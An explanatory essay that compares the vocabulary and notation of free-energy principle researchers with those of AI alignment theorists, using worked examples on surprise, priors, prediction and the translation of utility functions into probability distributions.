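# Jargon, publication culture and legibility between the free-energy principle community and alignment theorists

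## The two communities and what a barrier to reading is

The free-energy principle (FEP) is a mathematical account of how living things, and brains in particular, maintain themselves in a changing world. It holds that an observer can describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as minimizing a statistical quantity called variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston began developing the idea in the early 2000s, and he and his collaborators have published on it mostly in academic journals. Alignment theorists do conceptual and mathematical research on how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and they publish mostly on internet forums. Both groups want to know what makes something an agent and what it takes for an agent to have a goal or a belief, so each has reason to read the other's work closely. Where they have not, the cause could be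 disagreement, or the words, notation and places of publication could have made the work hard to find or understand.

### From the visual cortex to all living things

Friston made his name in brain imaging. Lu (2024), in *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle*, credits him with inventing statistical parametric mapping, voxel-based morphometry and dynamic causal modelling, which are techniques for analysing brain scans. The free-energy principle grew out of a model of vision that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in the 1990s, in which the visual cortex predicts its own input and passes on only the errors. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, presents Friston's framework as an extension of that model, with the sensory cortex inferring the most likely features of whatever caused the noisy signals it receives.

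Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, recount how the claim then widened. In 2003 Friston was writing about the visual cortex. By 2006 he held that minimizing free energy is almost everything the brain does, including action, and by 2012 that it is almost everything any biological system does. Working models of perception lent the early claims some support, but the claim about all of life rests on mathematical argument, and Mann and colleagues think it is still up to its proponents to find empirical support.

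In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) gave a version of that argument, which he called a heuristic proof. It depends on a Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. A cell membrane can serve as one. A candle flame has none, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. Friston concluded that if a system has a Markov blanket and its behaviour settles into stable long-run averages, its internal states will appear to minimize free energy. This conclusion is about how the system can be described, and it leaves open whether anything inside the system performs the calculation.

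Nine years later Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, put the guiding question as "if things exist, what must they do?" They compared the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics and granted that nobody can falsify it as mathematics. But one can falsify a model that uses the principle to describe a particular organism.

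### What free energy measures

Such a model is called a generative model. It is a joint probability distribution, p(o,s), over hidden causes s and the observations o that they produce. Mann and colleagues illustrate it with a cat that is always in the kitchen or the bedroom and always either meowing or purring. Its owner has recorded that the cat is in the kitchen meowing 40% of the time, in the kitchen purring 20%, in the bedroom meowing 10%, and in the bedroom purring 30%. These four probabilities make up the whole model. One day the owner, sitting in the living room, hears a meow and wants to know where the cat is.

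The surprise (or surprisal) of the meow is −log p(o), the negative log probability of the observation under the model. Meowing accounts for 40% plus 10% of the tally, so p(o) is 0.5 and the surprise is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. The owner need not feel surprised. Calculating p(o) requires adding up the probabilities for every possible hidden cause, which is trivial with two rooms. When there are many causes and they vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral that is often impossible to compute.

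Variational free energy is a way round this. Let q(s) stand for the owner's beliefs about the hidden cause, again as a probability distribution. Then:

F = E_q[log q(s) − log p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − log p(o)

E_q is an average over the hidden causes, weighted by their probability under q. The first version compares the probability the beliefs give each cause with the probability the model gives that cause and the observation together. It uses only the beliefs, the model and the sound, all of which the owner already has.

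The second version follows because p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), so its logarithm is log p(s|o) plus log p(o). Since log p(o) does not depend on s, it comes out of the average. The remaining average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the owner's beliefs are from p(s|o), the beliefs Bayes' theorem would give after the meow. The last term, −log p(o), is the surprise.

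A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, which makes it an upper bound. In the cat example, an owner who ignores the meow and keeps the tally's overall probabilities, 60% kitchen and 40% bedroom, has a free energy of about 0.80. An owner who updates to 80% kitchen and 20% bedroom, as Bayes' theorem requires, lowers it to 0.69, which is the surprise itself and the lowest value any beliefs can give.

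Changing its beliefs lets an agent shrink the KL term but not the surprise. To lower the surprise as well, it has to act to get different observations. Active inference, the theory of perception and action that developed alongside the FEP, holds that an agent acts to bring about the observations its model prefers. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, illustrated this with a cup of tea in a podcast interview, *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024). Someone who expects to be holding a cup in a few seconds, but isn't holding one yet, can either drop the expectation or reach out and make it true. Some expectations, such as the one for normal body temperature, never change in response to evidence, and these function as goals. (For planning, the theory uses a related score, expected free energy.) Kulveit thought that few neuroscientists would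 now dispute that brains predict their sensory input, but that they are still divided over whether the same machinery produces action.

Machine learning practitioners maximize −F, which they call the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. This is equivalent to minimizing F. Eli Sennesh, then a doctoral student, pointed this out in the comments on *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), a LessWrong post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Sennesh called the procedure normal and understandable, and wrote that "those of us who aren't Friston do it all the time". An alignment theorist trained in machine learning has therefore probably already seen the central formula under another name.

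### The forums, and the people in between

The group around the FEP is fairly small. Mann and colleagues say outsiders struggle with the framework partly because a few dedicated researchers developed it quickly, and its scope grew faster than its accessibility. The group's members do not all work in neuroscience departments. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, who wrote *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), between them have posts at University College London's imaging centre, in mathematics and physics at Stony Brook University, and at VERSES, an AI company.

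Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that seeks exact definitions of agents, goals and beliefs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much of the early work. A common starting point is the ideal agent of decision theory. Its beliefs are probabilities, and its goals are expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent maximizes the expected value of that number. Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, where anyone can register and write, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for researchers.

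The Alignment Forum has a wiki entry on the principle, *Free Energy Principle* (Leventov and plex, 2022), which presents active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by reward, and mentions a possible approach to alignment that builds on it. Its opening definition is looser than Friston's. It describes systems "motivated to minimize prediction errors", while Friston wrote that systems appear to minimize free energy. Someone who reads only the wiki entry therefore comes away with a bolder psychological claim than the one Friston tried to prove. The two quantities are also not interchangeable. Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes its statement that free energy reduces to prediction error under some conditions.

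Kulveit is one of a few people who know both literatures. He told Filan that much of what alignment researchers had come up with for describing language models, such as the popular picture of a model as a "simulator", looked to him like old concepts from active inference with new names. He also said that something like a physics of intelligent systems would improve the chances of aligning AI. He is not a neutral judge of the overlap, since he had just published a paper on language models as unusual active inference agents. But Sennesh wrote in the *God Help Us* thread that he had presented free-energy work at MIRI the previous March, and that everyone there was as confused as Alexander. This is his own account of one talk, and the confusion could have come from the theory, the talk or the audience.

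### Telling a barrier from a disagreement

A legibility barrier is anything that stops a competent reader from finding out what a text claims, as opposed to a reason for rejecting the claim. A user called jamii described several in the same thread. He had questioned Friston after a guest lecture and then spent days on the literature, trying to apply the theory to a multi-armed bandit, a standard exercise in which an agent chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. He reported that few papers had concrete examples, and that those that did often skipped important steps of the mathematics and used inconsistent notation. A correct theory could be presented with all of these faults. A venue can also be a barrier if it keeps readers from coming across a paper.

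Real objections are often mixed with complaints of this sort. One way to tell them apart is to restate the claim clearly, in a form that the people who hold the theory accept, and check whether the objection still holds. Their acceptance is needed because a critic can easily make a theory look foolish by restating it. A sympathetic interpreter can also leave out the part that people were objecting to without saying so.

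The "dark room" objection, in its simplest form, fails the test. The objection is that organisms that minimize surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) attributes this to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". In the theory, surprise is relative to a particular generative model, and an animal's model includes expectations about food, water and warmth. Suppose the model gives a day without food a probability of one in a thousand. The surprise of that day is about 6.9, compared with 0.1 for a day to which the model gives 90%. The dark room is then one of the most surprising places an animal could choose, so the objection no longer applies. Lundh still found the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeating it in a recent book, and answered him in much the same terms.

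Clearer wording of the free-energy principle would not answer an objection by Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a background in physics, because he already accepts its proponents' own wording. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) agrees with Friston that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology, but questions whether it helps anyone think. His example is two thermostats wired to one heater so that it comes on only when both call for heat. People who think of a thermostat as a feedback control system will see at once how this setup behaves, but Byrnes bets that people who think of it as "predicting" a constant temperature will have a hard time.

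Friston and colleagues partly agree with him. They say that the description is probably not useful in itself, but is valuable because it lets researchers build simulations of particular organisms. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), a forum post that goes through his arguments one at a time, concedes that some are valid but says they are not strong enough to justify giving up the principle. The two sides understand each other well enough here, but they disagree about what the principle is useful for.

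Mixed cases are common, and the dark room problem becomes one when better-prepared critics raise it. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answered the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone by explaining that an agent's predictions are biased towards favourable outcomes. The brain keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, so the agent looks for food. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, accepted that restatement for the sake of argument and objected again. They wrote that an optimistic prediction is a prediction that you will get what you want, so the theory needs the desires it was meant to do without. They also pointed out that people try to defeat some of their predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash, although the theory implies that the expectation should push them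 towards drinking.

Van de Cruys and colleagues say that whether an agent acts on a prediction or revises it depends on the prediction's precision, meaning the confidence it carries. Perhaps the drinker's expectation of staying sober has the higher precision. But then somebody has to say which expectation gets the precision without looking at what the drinker does, and that is close to what Sun and Firestone were asking for. So the simple version of the dark room problem is resolved, but a harder one about desire remains. Andrew Sims (2017) had already argued that the problem is a cluster of related concerns rather than a single argument, so the test has to be applied to each concern separately.

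The evidence on barriers to reading is lopsided. Apart from exchanges in journals, the record of how readers reacted consists mostly of forum comments and interviews, which over-represent irritated and unusually persistent readers. Alexander's post drew 44 comments, at least eleven of them from Sennesh, who said he had spent two years working through the free-energy papers. Another reader, jamii, announced that he would put no more effort into the subject unless someone produced a working solution to a standard problem. Most readers who give up on a paper do not announce it, so those whom a barrier stopped completely are the least likely to have left any trace.

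## Ordinary words used in technical senses

A newcomer who meets "Markov blanket" knows to look for a definition, because the phrase means nothing in ordinary English. "Belief" and "surprise" don't seem to need defining, so a reader can finish a paper with the everyday meanings in mind and write an objection to a claim the paper doesn't make. Misreadings of this kind therefore leave more written traces than cases where a reader gives up on an unfamiliar term.

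Writers on active inference sometimes make this worse. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) includes a high-level introduction for unfamiliar readers. In one sentence of it, agents fulfill their "prior preferences" by minimizing the discrepancies between "prior predictions or expectations" and the data, and these discrepancies are "also known as *surprisal*, formally measured as *free energy*". But surprisal and free energy are different quantities, since the owner who ignored the cat's meow had a surprise of 0.69 and a free energy of 0.80. A preference is different from both, because it is a distribution over future observations.

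### Beliefs without a believer

In everyday use, a belief is something that a person takes to be true. Roman Leventov, who wrote *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, explained in the comments that "belief" in active inference is a purely technical term for a probability distribution over several factors. A belief in this sense doesn't need a person to hold it. Leventov was even willing to say that a rock "learns" about its surroundings, because its temperature amounts to an inference about the temperature outside.

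He said this in the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, where another commenter had hoped that the principle would help people see bacteria as creatures that learn about their environments. Byrnes answered that an organism in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn, but the principle would still apply to it, so the principle can't imply that bacteria learn. He is right about learning in the ordinary sense. Leventov's rock learns only in the sense that its inside varies with its outside, which is not what the commenter meant. Friston points out in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the founding papers are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to". These phrases are easy to skim over and are often the only sign that a word has its technical sense.

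In the blog post *The lure of free energy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worked through a misreading of "belief" and then corrected it. If acting means bringing your sensory input into line with your picture of the world, then someone reaching for a slice of pizza must already picture himself eating it. Schwarz called this "clearly nuts". People reach for pizza because they know they aren't eating it and want to be, and someone who believed he was already eating it would have trouble locating it on the plate.

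A closer look at Friston's papers suggested to Schwarz that there had to be two distributions, one for the present state and one for the goal. He proposed building the second by asking what the agent would expect to see and feel if it had already reached out. Kulveit gave Filan a very similar account of picking up a teacup, in which the agent asks where its muscles are most likely to be, given that it will be holding the cup in a few seconds. This avoids the absurd result that an agent who wants a pizza would hallucinate one. Schwarz thought this version much more plausible but much less revolutionary, because the free energy that perception minimizes is now a different quantity from the one that action minimizes. Distinguishing the two senses of the term therefore gives up some of the promised unification.

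### Surprise and the dark room

In 2018 a LessWrong commenter suspected that the dark-room problem began when people turned the mathematics into prose. Sennesh agreed, explaining that readers were confusing surprise under a generative model with the unpredictability of the raw sense data, measured only by how often each sensation actually occurs. Substituting the second for the first makes the whole theory fail.

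Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.7 at any moment and darkness 0.3. Light and darkness occur in those proportions outdoors, but the room is always dark.

| | Average surprise in the dark room | Average surprise outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against the actual frequencies in that place | 0 | 0.61 |
| Measured against the animal's model | 1.20 | 0.61 |

By the first measure the animal should stay in the room, and by the second it should leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this contrast as H[S] versus H[S|m], where H is long-run average surprise, S the states and m the model. *Brain activity and cognition*, which compares Friston's theory with thermodynamics, also includes m in its definition of surprise, although the ordinary English word doesn't indicate a model.

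Even with this correction, a room that is always light would score 0.36 in the example, which is better than going outdoors. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the search for new experiences as a separate question from the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves" the dark-room problem, since prior preferences make long spells in the dark unexpected for a human, though perhaps not for a bat. Kulveit told Filan that, with nothing added, an active inference system would explore a little and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable.

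Readers who forget the model have misunderstood a word, but it is still reasonable to ask how food and daylight got into the model. The answer can't be "whatever is typical of the species" because, as Schwarz points out, almost all of the thousands of offspring that many insects have die very young, yet insects don't try to die young.

Byrnes goes further and accuses the theory's defenders of switching between the two senses. His example is DishBrain, a 2022 experiment by Kagan and colleagues in which cultured neurons on an electrode array controlled the paddle in a simulated game of Pong. The neurons received random stimulation after a miss and predictable stimulation after a hit. The experimenters reported that the neurons learned to play, and took this to fit active inference. Byrnes suspects cherry-picking and doubts that the neurons learned anything. But even if they did, he argues in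 the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, the "surprise" they avoided was plain unpredictability, which is the sense that the answer to the dark-room problem rejects. He has a point about the evidence. A dish of neurons has no hunger or body temperature to regulate, so its behaviour can't show that the other kind of surprise drives animals out of dark rooms.

### A prior that never updates

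"Prior" is awkward in another way, because alignment theorists already know it as a technical term. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the distribution someone starts with and then revises in light of evidence. Friston (2010) used the word this way in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*. When Chris Thornton asked how the brain could infer the causes of ambiguous sensations, Friston answered that priors resolve the ambiguity.

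Active inference also uses the term "fixed priors" for expectations that evidence never revises, such as the expectation of normal body temperature. Kulveit told Filan that this was "a super unfortunate choice of terminology", since "prior" normally means something else. Filan understood the mechanism and hesitated only over the name, restating the idea as a probability distribution "which you may or may not want to call a prior".

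Training in probability can make this usage harder to understand. Bayesians reflexively regard an agent as broken if it keeps expecting 37 degrees whatever its thermometer reads, but beginners don't. Ordinary, revisable beliefs can also work as goals. Kulveit has learned that he usually wears a sweater or jacket when it is ten degrees outside, and he says this expectation leads him to pick one up on the way out. Unlike his need for warmth, the expectation could be unlearned if he moved somewhere warmer.

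### Three quantities called free energy

"Free energy" has an older scientific meaning but no everyday one. In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy is U − TS, a system's internal energy minus its temperature times its entropy. It measures how much work the system can do at constant temperature. In 2015, a commenter on Schwarz's post had at first taken Friston to mean the closely related Gibbs free energy, and asked him to choose a less confusing name.

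A later commenter traced the name to machine learning and the "Helmholtz machine" of 1995, which minimized variational free energy and gave Friston much of his inspiration. The name makes sense once the formula is rearranged:

F = E_q[−log p(o,s)] − H[q]

The first term corresponds to energy, and H[q] is the entropy of the beliefs q, with the temperature set to one. But nobody could measure this free energy in joules. It depends on a choice of model, and it would have the same value for a brain and a computer with the same model, beliefs and observations.

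Many alignment researchers know a third free energy, from singular learning theory. This is a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, and alignment researchers use it to study what neural networks learn. For a network with weights w and n training examples x₁ to xₙ, it is:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) dw ≈ nL + λ log n

Here φ is a prior over the weights, L is roughly the best average loss the network can reach, and λ measures its effective complexity. The quantity shows how accuracy trades off against simplicity as the amount of data grows.

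The integral is the probability that the model gives to the whole training set. In Friston's vocabulary, the free energy of singular learning theory is a *surprise*, and what he calls free energy is an upper bound on it. An alignment researcher who uses Watanabe's definition will find the sentence "free energy is an upper bound on surprise" nearly empty, because the two quantities are the same. The unknowns also differ, since singular learning theory averages over a network's possible weights, while in Friston's examples the unknowns are usually causes in the world, such as a cat's location.

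### Whether a thermostat predicts anything

A prediction is ordinarily a statement about the future that may turn out to be wrong. Byrnes argues that much writing around the free-energy principle blurs the difference between this sense and a looser one. In his example, a weather-forecasting supercomputer predicts explicitly, while an old-fashioned thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it switches on the heater when the room gets cold. If both of them predict, he says, the word "practically loses all meaning". People may then forget that the human cortex, unlike a thermostat, can build detailed models and consult them when it plans.

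In the earlier version of *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes wrote that explicit prediction means creating a signal now that is optimized to approximate a later one. Leventov complained in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* that Byrnes hadn't defined his terms. He guessed that Byrnes was drawing the philosophical distinction between representationalism, the view that minds work through internal representations, and enactivism, the view that they work through their activity in the world. He cited five papers on the distinction but admitted that he barely understood this literature himself.

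In June 2026 Byrnes made his definition stricter. A predictor now has to update its model when the two signals disagree, and it may not "cheat". He alludes to a Polymarket betting scandal involving a hairdryer. Someone who bets on a warm day and then heats the thermometer has made a forecast come true, but this isn't forecasting. The new definition is clear enough to apply, and it excludes what active inference calls action, which is making predictions come true by changing the world. Byrnes can use the word this way, but his definition can't show that the brain has separate machinery for predicting and acting.

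Some writers on the free-energy principle draw almost the same distinction as Byrnes. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), published a year before his post, discusses the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates the speed of an engine. The paper says that an observer can describe the governor as performing inference, but that it is better to think of it as *being* a model of its environment, whereas brains *have* models. Under the paper's test, crediting a system with a model should lead to new, testable predictions. Byrnes allows that the distinction may appear "somewhere in the fine print", so his complaint is about how often authors leave it out, and his only evidence for that is his impression as a reader.

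In the comments on his own post, Byrnes asked Leventov whether it was unhelpful, or even incorrect, to say that a thermostat predicts a constant temperature. Leventov replied that it was unhelpful but not incorrect, like calling a group a semigroup. In algebra, every group is also a semigroup, a structure with fewer requirements, so the description is true but leaves out what makes groups special. He added that the thermostat actually "predicts", or "has preference for", a range of temperatures with different probabilities. The two men agree about what the device does and that feedback control is the more useful description, so this part of the objection was about vocabulary, and replacing "predicts" with "has preference for" would resolve it.

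Byrnes and Leventov also disagree about which level of description is worth having, and a better word for "prediction" wouldn't resolve that. Byrnes argues that the brain can't use a single algorithm both to fit its predictions to the world and to fit the world to its predictions. When a sensory prediction fails, the senses immediately supply the right answer, but when an action fails, the brain has to learn by trial and error what would have worked. Leventov accepts that the two processes usually run separately, but he still wants a theory of the combined system because perception exists to guide action.

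### Simulators and simulacra

Neuroscientists reading an alignment forum have the same trouble with its vocabulary. In 2026, Byrnes clarified "prediction" partly by referring to "superforecasting" and the "scout mindset", which LessWrong readers know as skilled forecasting and wanting to see what is true rather than to win an argument. He also uses "gears-level", which describes an understanding of a system's parts and how each affects the others.

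"Simulator" is more treacherous than any of these, because neuroscientists run simulations all the time. A series of forum posts by a writer called Janus gave the word a special sense. There the simulator is the language model itself, which learns to predict text, and a simulacrum is something that it simulates, such as a character in a dialogue. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, drew up a table for translating these terms into those of predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input. In substance it runs:

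| Simulator vocabulary | Predictive-processing vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Generative model |
| Predictive loss on a self-supervised dataset | Minimization of prediction error |
| Self-supervised | Self-supervised, though authors often omit the word |
| Incentive to reverse-engineer the "semantic physics" of the training data | Learning a robust model of the world |
| Simulacrum | (left empty) |
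| Next token in the training data | Sensory input |

"Self-supervised" means that the data supply the right answers, as when a model guesses the next word and then sees it. The "semantic physics" is the set of regularities that govern how a text continues. Kulveit and Hadshar also translate some terms that are not in the table, such as "rollout", in which a model generates a continuation step by step. They match this to a brain sampling possible actions and their outcomes. They explain the difference between a simulator and its simulacra only by comparison with people, who spend much of their time simulating other people's minds.

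Kulveit's claim that alignment researchers reinvented known concepts under new names has some support here. He and Hadshar say it is hard to find any deep conceptual difference between a generative model and either a simulator or the "predictive models" described by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Most rows of the table match well, but a table of equivalents can't show where anyone got an idea. "Generative model" was already a standard term in machine learning, so researchers who wrote about language models could have started from that field's concept rather than reinventing one from neuroscience. The empty cell also suggests that predictive processing had no ready word for what "simulacrum" describes.

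Kulveit and Hadshar also list differences that aren't just terminological. The simulator picture assumes that the model doesn't act on the world, whereas active inference treats perception and action together. Predictive processing assumes that learning is continuous, with no separate stages of training and use. The usual account of humans also includes fixed priors.

They think the assumption about action is wrong even for language models. People post a model's text on the web and carry out its plans, and later models train on the results. As this loop gets tighter, they argue, training will favour computations that pull the world towards the model's predictions, even if the model doesn't want anything. Someone thinking only of a "pure simulator" could easily miss this. But they add that readers who dislike the terms of active inference can think of it as a control loop between the model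 and the world. The neuroscientists' vocabulary helped them notice the problem, but anyone can state the conclusion without it. A LessWrong reader who later nominated the post for the site's annual review wrote that it now seemed obvious but hadn't been at the time, which suggests that the two vocabularies differ in more than their labels.

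## Goals written as probabilities and goals written as utilities

The two groups' notation differs most when they write down a goal. An alignment theorist writes a utility function U, while a paper on active inference uses a prior preference, a probability distribution in which the outcomes the agent wants are the likely ones. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) calls preferred outcomes "prior beliefs". A reader used to utility functions may not see how a probability distribution could be a goal.

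### An answer on LessWrong

Around the time of his 2018 post on Friston, Scott Alexander asked what distribution could stand for "maximize paperclips", the stock example of a simple goal in alignment. Would worlds with lots of paperclips get 100% and worlds with none 0%? What about worlds with 5, 10 or 200? Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the LessWrong thread that he knew nothing about the discussion but that this question was easy:

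P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

Here w is a possible world and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra paperclip multiplies a world's probability by a fixed factor, perhaps 1.1 for an agent that rather likes paperclips and 2 for one that really wants them. With a factor of 1.1, a world with 5 paperclips is 1.6 times as probable as a world with none, a world with 10 is 2.6 times as probable, and a world with 200 about 190 million times. (The number of paperclips needs an upper limit, or Z is infinite.)

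Taking logarithms gives log P(w) = U(w) − log Z. Since log Z is the same for every world, an agent that maximizes the average of log P also maximizes the average of U. Surprise is −log P, so avoiding surprise under P is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, had found the notation a barrier. After reading one line from someone outside the field, she replied that she finally understood what active inference was about.

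She may have understood a simpler theory than Friston's, though. Christiano added that "minimizing prediction error" could describe two procedures. An agent could mix its preferences into its forecast of its own behaviour and then do what it forecast, which is just a roundabout way of having beliefs and goals. Or it could plan so that its future observations match its predictions. He guessed that Friston meant the second. He doubted that people work that way, but admitted that he didn't know the area.

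Sennesh gave the thread a looser translation, in which a goal specifies how often the agent wants to see each outcome. A reader objected that someone who values apples at 3 units and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not a 75/25 split. Sennesh asked why such a person would then pay anything for an orange. That question doesn't settle the dispute, because an orange can be worth something to a person who always takes the apple when both are on offer.

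Christiano's formula gives apples a probability of 88% rather than 75%, but the objection depends more on what the agent does with the distribution P. An agent that maximizes average log P takes an apple every time. The reader's objection applies to an agent that tries to make its outcomes match P, because it takes an orange 12% of the time.

### Where the translation fails

A commenter called vV_Vv objected that Christiano's two descriptions of a goal were not equivalent. Utilities have no natural scale. Multiplying U by ten doesn't change any choice an expected-utility maximizer makes, but exp(10U) is far more peaked than exp(U). The translation therefore needs an extra number β, so that P(w) is proportional to exp(βU(w)). Physicists call β an inverse temperature, and a higher β means a sharper preference.

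vV_Vv also gave an example in which the two approaches recommend different actions. The version here has rounder utilities and is only an illustration. There are two outcomes, 0 and 1, with U(0) = 1 and U(1) = 0. Action A leads to outcome 0 with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.5. Let Q be the distribution of outcomes that an action produces. With β = 1, the preference distribution P gives outcome 0 a probability of 0.73 and outcome 1 a probability of 0.27.

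| Quantity | A | B | A, with U × 10 | B, with U × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 9.90 | 5.00 |
| Average surprise, −E_Q[log P] (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| KL[Q‖P] (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 4.31 |
| −E_P[log Q] (lower is better) | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Expected utility and average surprise both rank A above B at either scale. The KL divergence, where lower is better, ranks B above A unless U is multiplied by about 1.3 or more. It equals the average surprise minus the entropy of Q, so a less predictable result lowers the divergence if the average surprise stays the same. The divergence is 0.323 − 0.056 = 0.267 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for A and 0.813 − 0.693 = 0.120 nats for B, because the coin flip's higher entropy more than offsets its higher average surprise.

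vV_Vv's own figures came from the quantity in the last row, which averages log Q over P. Christiano had proposed averaging log P over Q, and for that quantity the equivalence is exact. vV_Vv saw that swapping the distributions would restore A, but answered that inference doesn't normally work that way. Christiano then agreed that his formulation favoured actions that generate entropy, which is true of the KL divergence but not of the quantity he had first described.

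He suggested assigning probabilities to actions instead, each proportional to the exponential of the action's expected utility. In the example, this gives A 62% and B 38%, or about 99% and 1% if U is multiplied by ten. So the one-line formula did need a temperature and an explicit objective, and even well-prepared readers had trouble keeping track of which objective they were discussing.

### The same idea from the alignment side

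In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth derived the same formula from description lengths. An efficient code gives each outcome a description of length −log P, so more probable outcomes get shorter descriptions. An agent that maximizes U therefore shortens the description of the world in a code designed for P. Wentworth kept the free constant β and noted that it does not affect behaviour as long as the agent minimizes average description length.

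He then split that average into the entropy of Q plus KL[Q‖P], which is the sum above rearranged. A maximizer of expected utility therefore makes the world both more predictable and more like P. An agent that minimizes only the KL divergence aims only to make the world more like P.

The omission doesn't matter if every action leaves the same entropy, and Wentworth showed how to arrange this. Suppose the 99% lottery behind A and the coin flip behind B both take place whatever the agent does, and both results count as part of the outcome. The agent only chooses which of the two determines whether it gets 0 or 1. The entropy is then the same for both actions, so minimizing the KL divergence selects A. Whether the two notations agree can thus depend on how much of the world the modeller includes in an "outcome".

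Wentworth ended his post by guessing that Friston had already said all this but that "it has yet to be distilled and disseminated to the rest of us". A reader compared the formulas and confirmed the guess. The part of Friston's objective that represents goals is Wentworth's average description length, and Friston often builds P by exponentiating a utility function. Wentworth had independently worked out an idea that was already in the journals and that Christiano had partly explained on the same forum three years earlier. This is only one case, but it shows more directly than complaints about difficult papers that the barrier can lead people to redo existing work.

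There is still disagreement about whether goals concern the world or the agent's observations. In the 2018 thread, a reader told Sennesh that utility functions are about the world, not about what the agent sees. Sennesh replied that how to turn "X happens" into a list of the observations to expect if X happens was an open problem. In a 2023 discussion, Leventov argued that a utility function can only apply to observations, since an agent has nothing else, and that real goals are never perfectly sharp, so a distribution describes them better.

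His first step is weak because an agent's goals need not be about its observations, even though its evidence consists of them. A parent who buys life insurance, for example, cares about events after their own death. Active inference allows for preferences about both observations and the world itself, which is one reason its proponents have more than one objective.

### Expected free energy

For planning, active inference scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower is better. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, define it as risk plus ambiguity:

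G = KL[Q(s)‖P(s)] + E_Q[H(o|s)]

Q(s) is now the distribution of states that the agent predicts under the plan, and P(s) is the distribution it prefers. Risk is the divergence between them. H(o|s) is the entropy of the observations that state s would produce, and its average is the ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues compare the effect of ambiguity to searching for lost keys under a streetlight, where people could at least tell whether the keys were there.

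"Risk" is another ordinary word with a technical sense. In economics, a risk-averse person prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff. In the table above, however, the coin flip has the lower risk.

With preferences over observations instead of states, expected free energy can take a form that is easier to compare with utility:

G = −(information gain) − E_Q[log P(o)]

Information gain is how far the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the state. If P(o) is proportional to exp(βU(o)), the last term becomes −βE_Q[U(o)] plus a constant. Expected free energy then ranks plans as expected utility does whenever every plan offers the same information gain. Information gain is the same for every plan if each plan's outcome is certain, or if observations reveal nothing about states. The rankings also match in the limit as β grows, because expected utility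 then outweighs information gain unless two plans have equal expected utility.

Seeing the state perfectly isn't enough. Finding out how a coin landed counts as information gain, so B in the example would gain 0.69 nats and A only 0.06. When the state is seen perfectly, G equals the KL divergence.

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate what the extra term contributes with a T-shaped maze in which the agent has two moves. One upper arm pays $1,000 for each move spent there, the other costs $1,000, and a cue at the bottom reveals which is which. Their active inference agent reads the cue and then collects $1,000 for certain. For their reward maximizer, every option on the first move has an average reward of $0, so it chooses at random, and a quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing.

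An alignment theorist's ideal agent would never stay in the middle, because it maximizes expected utility over both moves together. Staying is worth $0 on average. Going to the cue or either upper arm is worth $1,000, because the agent then knows where to go next. Information that will be useful later already raises expected utility, and the comparison leaves this out.

An ideal agent whose utility was linear in money would still be indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Da Costa and colleagues attribute the preference for certainty to the risk term. But the preferences they list are also linear in dollars, and under those preferences, moving first to the cue carries the same risk as moving first to an upper arm, because the average log preference and the agent's uncertainty about the layout are the same for both moves.

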